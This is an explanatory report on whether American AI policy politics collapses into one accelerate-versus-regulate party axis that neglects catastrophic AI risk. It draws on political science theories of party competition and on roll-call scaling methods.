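# AI Policy and Party Politics: Whether the Debate Reduces to One Partisan Axis and Leaves Safety Out

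## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy is the set of laws, executive orders and agency rules that governments use to influence how companies build AI systems and how people use them. In the United States, where Democrats and Republicans hold almost every elected office, AI policy has recently moved from specialist hearings into election campaigns. Some people complain that the American debate has been reduced to whether to accelerate AI or regulate it, with one party on each side. On this view, someone who worries mainly about severe harm from the most advanced systems may find that neither party's proposals address that concern.

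That complaint, the one-axis claim for short, is really three statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. (One scale) People's positions on AI fall along a single line, so that knowing what someone thinks about one AI question is enough to predict the rest.
2. (Party match) The line is the party line, with Republicans toward the accelerate end and Democrats toward the regulate end.
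3. (No party for safety) Neither party offers policies aimed at severe harm from advanced AI.

Testing whether opinions on AI fit a single scale requires the same people's answers to many AI questions, such as whether labs should have to accept audits, whether a town may refuse a data center, and whether developers should pay for damage their systems do. If one ranking of those people predicts nearly all the answers, a single scale is enough. The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which answers differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that accounts for most of the remaining difference. If the second direction adds very little, the debate has one dimension. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people rate chatbots' answers, applied this method to Americans' positions on general political issues.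 Positions varied most along the liberal-conservative direction, but almost as much along the next one. Because each respondent gave a position on only four issues, and the issues weren't specific to AI, the result doesn't show whether opinions on AI fit a single scale, but it gives some reason not to assume that they do.

Whether the AI debate has a single axis is a separate question from whether that axis matches party, because one dividing line can run through both parties. Mehlman and Perault (2024), in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, described such a line, between people who trust government to write good AI rules and people who expect rules to stifle competition. A British parliamentary report had cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute for the same warning, that big AI companies might turn regulation to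 their own advantage. In Congress, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune introduced an AI bill together, although they had failed to agree on app stores or online news. These few alliances, from the year and a half after ChatGPT's release, show that a single axis can exist without matching party, but not that this was typical.

The statement about safety needs a different kind of evidence, namely what each party's leaders promise, bring to a vote and pass. A bill from one senator doesn't show what the party as a whole offers. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, made a similar claim in September, writing that neither party was willing to use the public's mistrust of AI labs before the November elections. But mistrust of the labs is broader than fear of severe harm, and a party could act on that mistrust without addressing severe harm.

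AI policy could also become thoroughly partisan without leaving safety out. If the party that favors regulation takes up safety along with its other AI concerns, the debate would still run along a single scale that matches party, but the claim that safety is left out would be false. Progress on safety would then depend on that party's success, and the other party would have a reason to oppose safety measures.

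### Two questions, four positions

A hypothetical example shows how voters can end up with no party that shares their views. A hundred voters are asked whether companies should deploy new AI systems faster or slower, and whether the law should require safety tests. Party A campaigns for faster deployment and no required tests, while Party B wants slower deployment and required tests.

| | Tests required | No tests required |
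|---|---|---|
| Faster deployment | 25 voters, no party | 30 voters, Party A |
| Slower deployment | 30 voters, Party B | 15 voters, no party |

The forty voters who support "fast but tested" or "slow but untested" have no party to vote for that agrees with them on both questions. Fifty-five voters want speed and fifty-five want tests, so if each question went to its own vote, the public would choose fast but tested, which neither party offers. A researcher who looked only at legislators' votes would find that they fit a single scale perfectly, because every legislator who votes for speed also votes against tests. Votes in Congress can therefore fit one scale while voters' opinions vary along two, so the one-scale claim needs to be tested on lawmakers and voters separately.

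Real positions are messier, but examples near each cell are easy to find. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up President Donald Trump's approach as building faster, regulating less and beating China, which is almost exactly Party A. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and the Democratic representative Greg Casar go further than Party B. They want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human-level intelligence. By September 2026, Thune and Klobuchar were pursuing a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, which is closer to fast but tested than to Party A or Party B. For slow but untested, Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes a one-year moratorium on data centers, imposed by New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, through an executive order, that slows construction but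 does not make anyone test a model.

The fast-but-tested position may be a natural one. Leicht argues in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that accelerationists and safety advocates share more than they like to admit, including a basic understanding of the technology and a wish to see its potential realized. Polling also suggests that people can be alarmed about AI without wanting to delay it. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, while respondents split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries.

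Each of the two questions also has more than two possible answers. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump already roughly supports fast development with voluntary checks, so the dispute in the table is over whether checks should be a legal duty.

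### Safety concerns and other worries about AI

From here on, "safety concerns" means only worries about severe harm from advanced AI. They include catastrophic misuse, such as using a model to help start an epidemic or disable a power grid, and loss of human control, when a system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. They also include insecure models, which a thief or a hostile government could copy and run without safeguards. Fears about jobs, children, data centers, bias and privacy need separate names because they call for different laws. This does not mean they are less serious, and some of those harms are already happening.

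Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that favors caution, draws a similar line in Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, an article on AI skeptics in Trump's movement. Hornberger separates the skeptics' concerns into acute harms and existential and long-term risks, and adds that much of the current state legislation deals with immediate harms such as chatbots that exploit children. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas object to a cruder version of the split, the habit of treating "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as rival camps when the two communities overlap. Their objection is fair, but it concerns people rather than laws. A law that addresses job losses may do nothing about rogue AI systems, even if many of its supporters fear both.

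A party's support for regulation is a poor guide to whether it cares about loss of control. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Nathan Sanders and Schneier, 2026) urged candidates of either party to take up the cause of regulating AI. The harms it lists include job loss, the power of monopolistic technology companies, and the decay of journalism and education, but not loss of control. A party could adopt the entire list and accurately be called pro-regulation without ever requiring a test of a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. Loss of control is also missing from AP's list of the topics covered by the legislative framework that the Republican White House sent to Congress in March 2026. That list consists of children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education.

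Data centers are the hardest case because limiting them might seem to limit advanced AI as well. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, gives two reasons to doubt this. Companies can build in another state or country, and engineers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more computing power. The center concludes that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process itself. It has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning about relocation holds up even if one does not share its fears.

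Campaign labels blur the same distinction. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts six factions in AI politics and notes that a campaign money tracker sorts them under two headings, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". The pro-safety heading covers both donors who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and a group Gage calls the AI Populists, who see the problem as who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

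### Who makes AI law in the United States

A federal law has to pass the 435-seat House of Representatives and the 100-seat Senate, and then get the president's signature. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. A Senate minority can also hold up most bills through the filibuster, which takes 60 votes to defeat. The party with a majority runs the committees, sets the calendar and can compel witnesses to testify.

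Trump, a Republican, holds the presidency until January 2029. Republicans still control both chambers in early December 2026, but Democrats won both in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Senate at 56 to 44 and the House at 259 to 173 or better. Even if every Democrat supported an AI safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and roughly thirty House Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and document requests will come before legislation for this reason, and notes that Democrats disagree among themselves over licensing, liability and taxation. The vote counts matter for the one-axis claim because, if positions on AI safety matched party exactly, safety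 legislation would be stuck until at least 2029 whatever the public thought of it, unless Congress could attach it to a spending or defense bill that the president felt unable to refuse.

Several states, including California, Colorado and New York, already regulate AI. Preemption is what happens when a federal law displaces state law. Suppose Congress made companies report serious AI incidents within 72 hours and a state required a report within 48. If the federal rule is a floor, the state's stricter deadline stands and only weaker state rules give way. If it is a ceiling, the 48-hour rule is displaced too. An opponent of regulation can therefore favor a federal AI law if it sets a weak ceiling. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Democratic representative Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, sets a federal floor,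 as do most Democratic proposals. Congress has not settled whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Such an order does not itself displace a state's law, but it can make keeping the law expensive.

### Who believes the claim, and who does not

Good recent evidence supports the view that AI policy is an ordinary partisan fight. Basu describes a president with "zero interest in hand-wringing" about AI's dangers and expects agreement on federal regulation to stay almost unimaginable until early 2029. After the elections, Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", while Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wanted a pause on advanced AI at the top of her party's agenda, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI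 Oversight in 120th Congress*. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has made the Republican argument that labs alarmed by the pace of development can slow themselves down without using Washington to slow their competitors, and House speaker Mike Johnson has repeated it.

Basu's account, though, describes one end of an axis much better than the other. Democrats have urgency but no shared doctrine, and some Republicans have departed from their end of the axis: Senator Josh Hawley is investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, a Trump ally then running for the Senate in Michigan, said that development must slow down. A year earlier, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) had described polarization between "accelerationists" and "safetyists", which are camps of commentators and donors, and considered it a mistake. Those camps form a single axis,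 but the paper leaves open whether it matches the party divide.

Other observers think AI divides the parties internally and creates alliances across them. Axios reports that centrist and progressive New York Democrats disagree over how long to stop data centers, Tea Party veterans are protesting against data centers that the Trump administration wants, and libertarian Republicans are finding common ground with progressives on surveillance. All three splits are real, but none concerns safety in the narrow sense. They are evidence against a single partisan scale for AI as a whole and leave open whether loss of control divides the parties.

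In *AIPolitics 18*, an essay from May 2026, the political scientist Saunders charts AI politics with party on one axis and pro-AI or anti-AI on the other. The AI axis divides the elites of both parties, which puts Hawley on the same side as Senator Elizabeth Warren. Saunders adds that the two agree more on whom to blame than on what to do, and that ordinary voters may not divide this way at all. He finds that none of the four quadrants offered much to a safety-minded company like Anthropic, which is close to the claim that no party stands for safety, seen from a company's side. However, his pro-AI Democratic quadrant includes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, a state law on transparency for frontier models, so the "pro-AI" label combines the two questions that the table above separates. Which quadrant looks empty depends on the choice of axes. *The missing quadrant in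 responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) instead charts how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects, and finds too little thinking in the quadrant that takes both seriously.

Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stronger AI rules, says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the issue is less partisan in Congress than Trump's stance would suggest. He names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators pushing for action. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but is much less hopeful about 67.

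A third group would say the complaint is backwards, because safety already gets more attention than it deserves. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks talk of doom is drawing attention away from immediate threats. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real risks worse. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for setting the terms of debate for years while reporters brush off the industry's critics. These complaints are mostly about news coverage, and extinction can dominate the news without any party proposing a bill about it.

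Some of the skeptics also accept more of the safety agenda than their titles suggest. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* calls the extinction warnings sincere but wrong and counterproductive, yet agrees that governments invest far too little against catastrophic risks such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that machines will have motives of their own, but warns that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with software that has no motives. This report counts catastrophic misuse as a safety concern, so a voter who shares these writers' doubts about rogue machines could still want mandatory tests and be looking for a party that offers them.

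## How competition between two parties removes or admits issues

In most American elections, a voter who wants AI companies to move fast and also wants mandatory safety tests has only two candidates with a real chance of winning. Political scientists have studied for more than seventy years why there are only two and what happens to issues that neither party takes up. Most of their examples are about slavery, civil rights, taxes and abortion. The mechanisms they describe should apply to AI too, but they have opposing effects, and a few would put safety on a party's platform.

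### Why there are two parties

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the mid-twentieth century that plurality elections favor two-party competition. In these elections, each district has one seat, which goes to the candidate with the most votes, even if that is well under half. Duverger thought this hurt small parties in two ways. The first is mechanical, since a party that comes third everywhere wins nothing. Ross Perot, for example, got 19% of the vote in the 1992 presidential election but none of the electoral votes that decide it. The second is psychological, since voters anticipate this result. Duverger imagined 100,000 moderates and 80,000 radicals choosing one representative. If two moderates run against one radical, the radical wins unless one of the moderates gets fewer than 20,000 votes, so moderate voters have a reason to unite behind whichever moderate looks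 stronger.

A party founded on AI safety that had 12% support in every district would win no seats. If most of that support came from voters who otherwise choose Democrats, the party would help elect Republicans.

Duverger's law is only a tendency. Grofman (2009), in *Duverger's Law of Plurality Voting*, warns that the law is easy to overstate and finds only one case that truly fits it. Canada votes by plurality but has more than two sizeable parties, because the two that compete can differ from district to district. In the United States, however, the two major parties have won an average of 98% of state and federal seats.

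*Rethinking Duverger's Law* (Taagepera and Grofman, 1985) found that the effective number of parties in a democracy was close to the number of issue dimensions plus one. The effective number gives large parties more weight. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of the parties' seat shares, so four equal parties give exactly 4, and the House that voters chose in November, at 259 seats to 173, gives 1.9. The number of issue dimensions comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who counted those that divided the parties in 22 democratic systems between 1945 and 1980, such as religion, foreign policy, and town against country. The United States had one dimension and 1.9 parties, while Finland had 3.5 dimensions and 5.0 parties. The rule is accurate to within about one party. The Netherlands, for example, had three dimensions and 4.9 parties, where the rule gives four.

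Duverger treated the number of parties as an effect of the voting system. Taagepera and Grofman put more weight on issues. They argue that societies with more lines of conflict tend to have more parties, and that two-party politics under plurality voting is the special case with one line of conflict. They also allow that a country with many conflicts may choose proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes, so that more than two can survive. A voting system may also change which conflicts people care about over the years. A correlation across 22 cases can't separate these possibilities, and Taagepera and Grofman left the mechanism to later work.

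If issues produce parties, a strong enough conflict over AI that cut across the existing party conflict would eventually create a new party or rearrange the existing two. If voting rules produce parties, the same two will remain, and a new issue will have to fit within them.

Lijphart counted an issue only if it divided the significant parties from each other, so the American score of one dimension does not prove that two parties squeeze out every other issue. The conflict between French and Dutch speakers in Belgium before 1970 did not count, because it divided the parties internally. An issue that splits Democrats and Republicans internally, as parts of the AI debate do now, would not count either. Two-party politics also looks one-dimensional because two platforms are two points, and a straight line always runs through two points, however many questions the platforms cover. Any other disagreement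 then shows up only among voters or inside the parties.

### One dimension and two

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs worked out what two vote-seeking parties do when only one dimension matters. Suppose voters are spread evenly along the accelerate-regulate axis, from 0 (no limits on AI) to 100 (a complete halt), and each votes for the nearer party. If one party stands at 30 and the other at 80, the dividing point is 55, and the party at 30 wins 55% of the vote. The losing party can move from 80 to 60, which shifts the dividing point to 45 and gives it 55%. Its rival then retakes the lead by moving to 50. The moves stop only when both parties stand at 50, the position of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. Neither party can then gain by moving.

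On one dimension, Downs's model predicts two similar parties in the middle. The complaint about AI is almost the opposite, that there is a party at each end. In the model, neither someone who wants a complete halt nor someone who wants no limits has a party. Taagepera and Grofman point out that parties may stop short of the center if voters who feel too far from both stay home. Later researchers found that the activists who choose the candidates are a bigger obstacle to reaching the center.

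With two dimensions, there is usually no position that is safe from defeat by another in a majority vote. The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that such a position exists only if voters' ideal points balance around it almost perfectly, so that for every voter who wants to move policy in one direction, another wants to move it the opposite way. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed in the 1970s that without that balance, a series of majority votes, each between two options, can in general lead from almost any policy to almost any other.

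The hundred voters in the earlier example can produce a small version of this. Since 55 of them want tests and 55 want speed, "fast but tested" beats "fast but untested" by 55 to 45, and "fast but untested" beats "slow but untested" by the same margin. Yet "slow but untested" can beat "fast but tested". Suppose the 30 voters who want speed without tests dislike tests more than they dislike delay, and the 30 who want slow deployment with tests care more about slowness than about tests. Both groups then prefer "slow but untested" to "fast but tested", and with the 15 voters whose first choice it is, they win by 75 to 25. Every package loses to some other package, and the one with the fewest natural supporters can defeat the one that wins on each question separately.

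Whoever sets the order of votes can then steer the outcome, provided people vote for what they prefer at each step. A committee chair who wants "fast but untested" first holds a vote in which "slow but untested" defeats "fast but tested", then puts the winner against "fast but untested", which wins. Real legislatures rarely cycle between options like this, partly because party leaders decide what comes to a vote.

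### How an issue stays out

E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) is the classic account of how politics excludes issues. Each conflict sorts people into sides. A new conflict that sorts them differently threatens the alliances formed around the old one, so politicians who want to exploit the new conflict have to play down the old one, and those who benefit from the old one have a strong reason to suppress the new one. *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics* (Layman, Carsey and colleagues, 2010) describes how later scholars built on this by arguing that when a cross-cutting issue appears, both parties at first say little about it and stay near the center. James Sundquist, a historian of party realignments, wrote that the leaders of both parties have a "powerful incentive to suppress or avoid" anything that endangers party unity. Even leaders of the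 smaller party have this incentive, because their jobs and status depend on the existing arrangement.

Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that the majority party in Congress works like a cartel. Its members give their leaders control over committees and the floor schedule, and the leaders use it to keep off the floor any bill that most of the party opposes. Suppose that in the House that takes office in January, 110 of 259 Democrats and 120 of 173 Republicans would support a bill requiring tests of frontier models. The bill would have 230 votes, more than the 218 needed, but 149 Democrats would oppose it, so Democratic leaders would have good reason never to schedule it. Its supporters could force a vote with a petition signed by 218 members, but some Democrats would have to defy their leaders to sign. Without a vote, there would be no record of the cross-party majority, and anyone measuring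 polarization from roll-call votes would find a cleaner partisan split than exists in members' opinions.

Frances Lee's *Beyond Ideology* (2009) gives a different reason why cross-party agreement fails. She found that senators often split by party on questions that have no obvious liberal or conservative side, and that the split widens when the president takes a position. A success for the president helps the president's party at the next election, so the other party has a reason to block it. An issue can therefore get plenty of attention while a compromise that many members of both parties would accept on its merits fails.

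Voters may also not notice what a party does. *A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) describes a party as a coalition of narrow interests that use nominations to get the policies they want, rather than an organization owned by ambitious politicians. These groups have to please voters only when an election requires it, and most voters know little about policy. The paper calls the range of policies that voters can't tell apart the "electoral blind spot". Inside it, the coalition can do what it likes. Much of AI safety law probably lies there. A voter may know whether a candidate is for or against "regulating AI", but will rarely know how much computing power makes a model count as a frontier model, or who pays the auditor, even though such details can decide whether a law covers any model at all.

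### When seventy voters out of a hundred lose

Issue bundling can keep a majority from getting the policy it wants on an issue, even when voters know exactly where the parties stand. *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) starts from the fact that a citizen casts one vote for a candidate who will decide many issues.

Two competing parties can both end up opposing a policy that most voters want, even if neither misreads the public. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want mandatory AI testing and 30 do not. Only 4 of the 70 supporters care enough about testing to choose a candidate over it, but 6 of the 30 opponents do. The other 90 voters decide on the economy or health care and split evenly, 45 to each party. If both parties support testing, the ten who vote on AI have no reason to prefer either, and the result is a tie. If one party then opposes testing, it gets its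 45 votes plus the 6 committed opponents and wins 51 to 49. Its rival's best reply is to oppose testing too, which restores the tie. Neither party can then gain by returning to support for testing, because it would lose 49 to 51.

Opinion is 70 to 30 in every row of the table, and only the salience changes, meaning how many people on each side vote based on the issue. One party always supports tests and the other opposes them, and the remaining voters split evenly between the parties.

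| Supporters who vote on testing | Opponents who vote on testing | Votes for the party that supports tests | Votes for the party that opposes tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 49 | 51 |
| 6 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 51 | 49 |
| 4 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 51 | 49 |
| 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 | 30 |

The result flips when the supporters who vote on testing outnumber the opponents who do. If a fifth of opponents vote on it, about 9% of supporters must do so to match them. Persuading more people to favor tests would barely help, since a new supporter who votes on the economy changes nothing. It would help if four more of the existing 70 supporters started voting on testing, or if four of the six committed opponents stopped.

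The parties in this example care only about winning. In Besley and Coate's model, the people who choose each party's candidate also have policy goals, but the result is the same. Suppose that party members value a win at 10 points for its effect on public spending, and would value a testing law at 2 points more. Opposing tests gives them a 50% chance of winning, and supporting them cuts it to 40%. Supporting tests therefore loses them 1 point on spending and gains them only 0.8 on testing, so they nominate an opponent of a law they want. If they valued the law at 3 points, the gain would be 1.2 and they would nominate a supporter. The proofs in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* also include a case in which each party nominates someone who shares its members' view of regulation. Public spending decides the election, and the winner's view determines regulation.

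Both versions depend on voters casting one vote that covers every issue. A ballot measure lets them vote on one issue separately, and Besley and Coate (2003) argue in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* that directly electing a regulator can do the same.

There is good evidence that small, intense groups influence politicians. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) opens with the Senate's failure to expand background checks on gun buyers in April 2013, a few months after the Sandy Hook school shooting, when polls put support at 90%. It then compares how US senators voted early and late in their six-year terms. Democrats were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights in their last two years. Republicans became more likely to vote for environmental protection, where the committed minority favors it, but only by 1 to 2 points. Neither party's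 senators shifted on abortion, because committed voters are about equally strong on both sides.

Several details make the shift hard to explain by anything except elections. Senators who were retiring or had won by very large margins did not shift. The shift also appeared only in states where the single-issue group was medium-sized, since senators can ignore a tiny group and already agree with a very large one. But Republican senators were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, a gap several times the size of the shift that an approaching election produced. Bouton and colleagues also chose issues on which lobbying money is scarce, whereas AI companies have plenty of it.

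### How an issue gets in

Parties sometimes take up new issues instead of suppressing them. William Riker, who studied political strategy, argued that losers introduce new issues. A party that keeps losing on the existing dimension looks for another that divides the winning coalition. Suppose the majority party has 55 of 100 voters, and 25 of them dislike its position on some neglected question. If the minority party takes up that question and 12 of the 25 care enough to switch, while 2 of its own voters leave, it goes from 45 votes to 55.

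Riker's favorite example was a question that Abraham Lincoln put to Stephen Douglas at Freeport, Illinois, in 1858, during their Senate race. Lincoln asked whether settlers in a US territory could lawfully keep slavery out. Answering no would anger Illinois voters that year, while answering yes would anger the Southern Democrats Douglas needed for the presidency in 1860. He said yes, kept his Senate seat, and two years later faced a Democratic party that had split in two. Campaign strategists now call this kind of question a wedge issue. It works only if it hurts the other party more than one's own, so leaders of divided parties tend to avoid such issues.

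A new issue can also become partisan slowly, without any single maneuver. Edward Carmines and James Stimson called this issue evolution, and their main case was race. In the 1950s both parties contained supporters and opponents of civil rights. In 1964 a Democratic president signed the Civil Rights Act, and the Republican nominee, Barry Goldwater, opposed it. Politicians and activists divided along party lines first, and ordinary voters followed over many years as they learned where each party stood. Most new issues fade when news coverage declines, before they divide the parties this way. Carmines and Stimson had earlier distinguished "easy" issues, which people judge by gut feeling and which concern goals, from "hard" issues, which are technical and concern means. Easy issues spread through the electorate much more readily. Whether to build a data center near a town is an easy issue, while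 what an auditor should check before a company releases a model is a hard one, though whether the technology could kill people might not be.

Primaries are another way for new issues to enter party politics. Since the reforms of the 1970s, American parties have chosen most of their candidates in primaries and caucuses, where few people vote and committed activists have a lot of influence. According to Layman and colleagues, candidates for the same nomination usually agree on the issues that define their party, so someone without the backing of its dominant wing gains by raising other issues that attract new people. George McGovern did this in 1972 with young opponents of the Vietnam War, who brought their cultural liberalism into the Democratic Party. Ronald Reagan's supporters did it before 1980 with evangelical Christians. Once such activists are in the party, later candidates adjust to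 them. George H. W. Bush favored abortion rights when he lost the Republican nomination in 1980 and opposed abortion when he won it in 1988.

This route doesn't depend on what most voters think, and a group too small to sway a general election can matter a great deal in a primary. So a few thousand people who fear advanced AI and vote in a primary could do more for testing than the 66 supporters in the example who vote based on other issues.

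### Displacement and extension

For a long time the usual view was Schattschneider's, that a new conflict between parties pushes the old one aside. Good Authority's *Our politics is polarized on more issues than ever before*, by researchers who dispute this view, describes a side benefit of such displacement. Parties that fought over one big question could still cooperate on the others.

Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey argue that American politics no longer works this way. They call the growth of party polarization on all the major domestic issues at once "conflict extension" (Carsey and Layman 2014, *How our partisan loyalties are driving polarization*). Their best evidence comes from surveys of national party convention delegates and other campaign activists between 1972 and 2004. In 1972 Democratic and Republican activists were already far apart on social welfare and race but much closer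 on cultural questions such as abortion. The cultural gap widened quickly until 1988, but the gaps on welfare and race did not narrow, as they should have if displacement were at work. After 1988 all three gaps grew. The questions changed between surveys, and only about a fifth of the delegates answered the online survey in 2004, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their exact size. *Party Polarization and Party Structuring of Policy Attitudes* (Layman and Carsey 2002) had reported the same pattern among ordinary voters.

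The two accounts differ on whether activists can change their minds. If their views are fixed, a party that firmly opposes abortion drives away its members who favor abortion rights, and one conflict replaces another. Layman and colleagues followed 911 activists from 1992 to 2000 and found that many who stayed in their party had moved toward its newer positions, with the most committed moving furthest. A person who joined the Republicans over taxes comes to oppose abortion too, partly because friends in the party do and partly because loyalty makes the party's arguments more convincing.

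In the example of the hundred voters, this would change how opinions on AI line up. At the start, 25 of the 55 voters who want speed also want tests, so a voter's view on speed is a poor guide to their view on tests. If party loyalty then shifted opinions over some years, until 5 of 50 "fast" voters and 45 of 50 "slow" voters wanted tests, a voter's view on speed would predict their view on tests in 90 cases out of 100. A researcher would report that a single scale is enough. But 50 voters would still want tests, and a party seeking votes would now have a reason to offer tests. Taagepera and Grofman mention a much older case of issues lining up, in Cyprus, where the Greeks were Orthodox and the Turks Muslim. Two parties could represent differences of both religion and ethnicity there, because both differences divided people into the same two groups.

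A growing party gap on AI would therefore fit several theories. They differ on how conflict over a new issue relates to conflict over all other issues, so telling them apart requires data on both. *Elite-level issue dynamics*, a study of how politicians' positions on culture-war issues changed between 1971 and 2008, criticizes earlier research for looking only at the gap between the parties.

### What each mechanism predicts for AI

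| Mechanism | What should happen with AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence on the median voter | Both parties offer similar, moderate AI policies | A lasting gap between the parties' platforms |
| Agenda control | Few floor votes on safety bills that split the majority party | Leaders schedule a bill that most of their own party opposes |
| Opposition for electoral gain | Each party's position depends on who is president | Positions stay put when the presidency changes hands |
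| Electoral blind spot | Organized groups settle the technical details | Candidates lose votes over thresholds or audit rules |
| Issue bundling | Neither party backs tests that most voters want | A party adopts tests although few supporters vote on them |
| Wedge issues | A party raises AI where its opponents disagree | Both parties avoid AI in close races |
| Conflict extension | Views on AI line up with views on taxes and abortion, and tests find a home in one party | Views on AI keep cutting across party for years |

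The simple prediction that both parties converge on the median voter already looks wrong for national leaders, since a president wants superintelligence and a senator wants to ban it. The agenda-control prediction will soon be tested, because from January Democratic leaders will have to choose whether to bring AI bills that divide their party to the floor. Republicans could use those divisions as a wedge, and Democrats could do the same with the Republicans' disagreement over data centers.

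Opposition for electoral gain and conflict extension would both produce a partisan split on AI, and they will be hard to tell apart until January 2029. If a Democrat then becomes president and promotes AI as a national project, Lee's argument suggests that Republicans will start warning about its dangers. But if the Republican position has become part of conservative identity by then, Republicans will probably keep it.

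Bundling and the blind spot both predict inaction on safety, but they lead to opposite advice. If bundling is the problem, few supporters of testing base their vote on it, so advocates need to raise its salience, which a detailed bill will not do. If the blind spot is the problem, voters can't follow the details, and more salience may only get advocates a law that sounds strict and covers very little.

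Displacement could also happen within AI policy. Data centers, jobs and chatbots that harm children are the easy issues, which candidates can explain in a sentence. If those become the partisan issues, Democrats and Republicans could fight about AI at every election and barely mention loss of control. Extension could lead to a better outcome, where the party that adopts the popular worries also adopts mandatory testing because its activists want it and the rest of the party doesn't much mind.

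## Whether lawmakers' positions on AI fit on one line

Most of these predictions depend on how members of Congress line up, which political scientists usually measure with roll-call votes. They take the votes from a two-year Congress and look for the left-to-right order of members that best accounts for who voted yes and who voted no. The method is harder to use for AI, partly because Congress has held few contested votes on the subject and because party loyalty alone can make one line fit the votes well.

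### How votes become positions

The method assumes that each member has an ideal point and that each vote is a choice between two outcomes, the policy if the bill passes and the policy if it fails. Members usually vote for the outcome nearer to their ideal point. *NOMINATE and American Political History* (Everson, Valelly and Wiseman) gives the example of a legislator who would like to spend $300 billion on defense. This legislator will almost certainly choose $300 billion over $200 billion, but could go either way between $299 billion and $301 billion. The legislator might still vote for $200 billion if a dovish niece promised dinner and the opera in return. The model counts a vote like that as an error, although the legislator had a reason for it.

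In the 1980s the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal turned this idea into a computer program, NOMINATE. Poole, Lewis and colleagues (2011), in *Scaling Roll Call Votes with wnominate in R*, set out the formula behind one version of it. On a single dimension, the value to a member of the bill passing is

u(yes) = β × exp(−w²d²/2)

where d is the distance from the member's ideal point to the policy that would result. The value of the bill failing, u(no), has the same form, with the distance to the other policy. The weight w sets how much the dimension matters, and β sets how strongly positions count compared with chance. The probability of a yes vote is then

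P(yes) = exp(u(yes)) / [exp(u(yes)) + exp(u(no))]

On a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), a bill that displaces state AI laws might move policy to 0.6 if it passes and leave it at −0.2 if it fails. With β at 15 and w at 0.5, the program's starting values, a member at 0.5 has a 71% probability of voting yes, a member at 0.9 has an 87% probability, and a member at −0.5 has a 13% probability. A member at 0.2, halfway between the two policies, is equally likely to vote yes or no, so the model predicts that everyone to the right of 0.2 votes yes and everyone to the left votes no.

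Nobody can observe these positions directly, so the program looks for the positions of members and bills that would make the actual votes as probable as possible. Everson and colleagues compare this to estimating the chance that a slot machine pays out when it has done so ten times in a hundred plays, where the best estimate is 10%. For a House of 435 members that takes 600 votes, the program has to estimate 1,635 numbers on one dimension, one for each member and two for each vote. It adjusts the bills' positions while holding the members' fixed, then adjusts the members' positions, then β and the weights, and repeats this until the estimates barely change.

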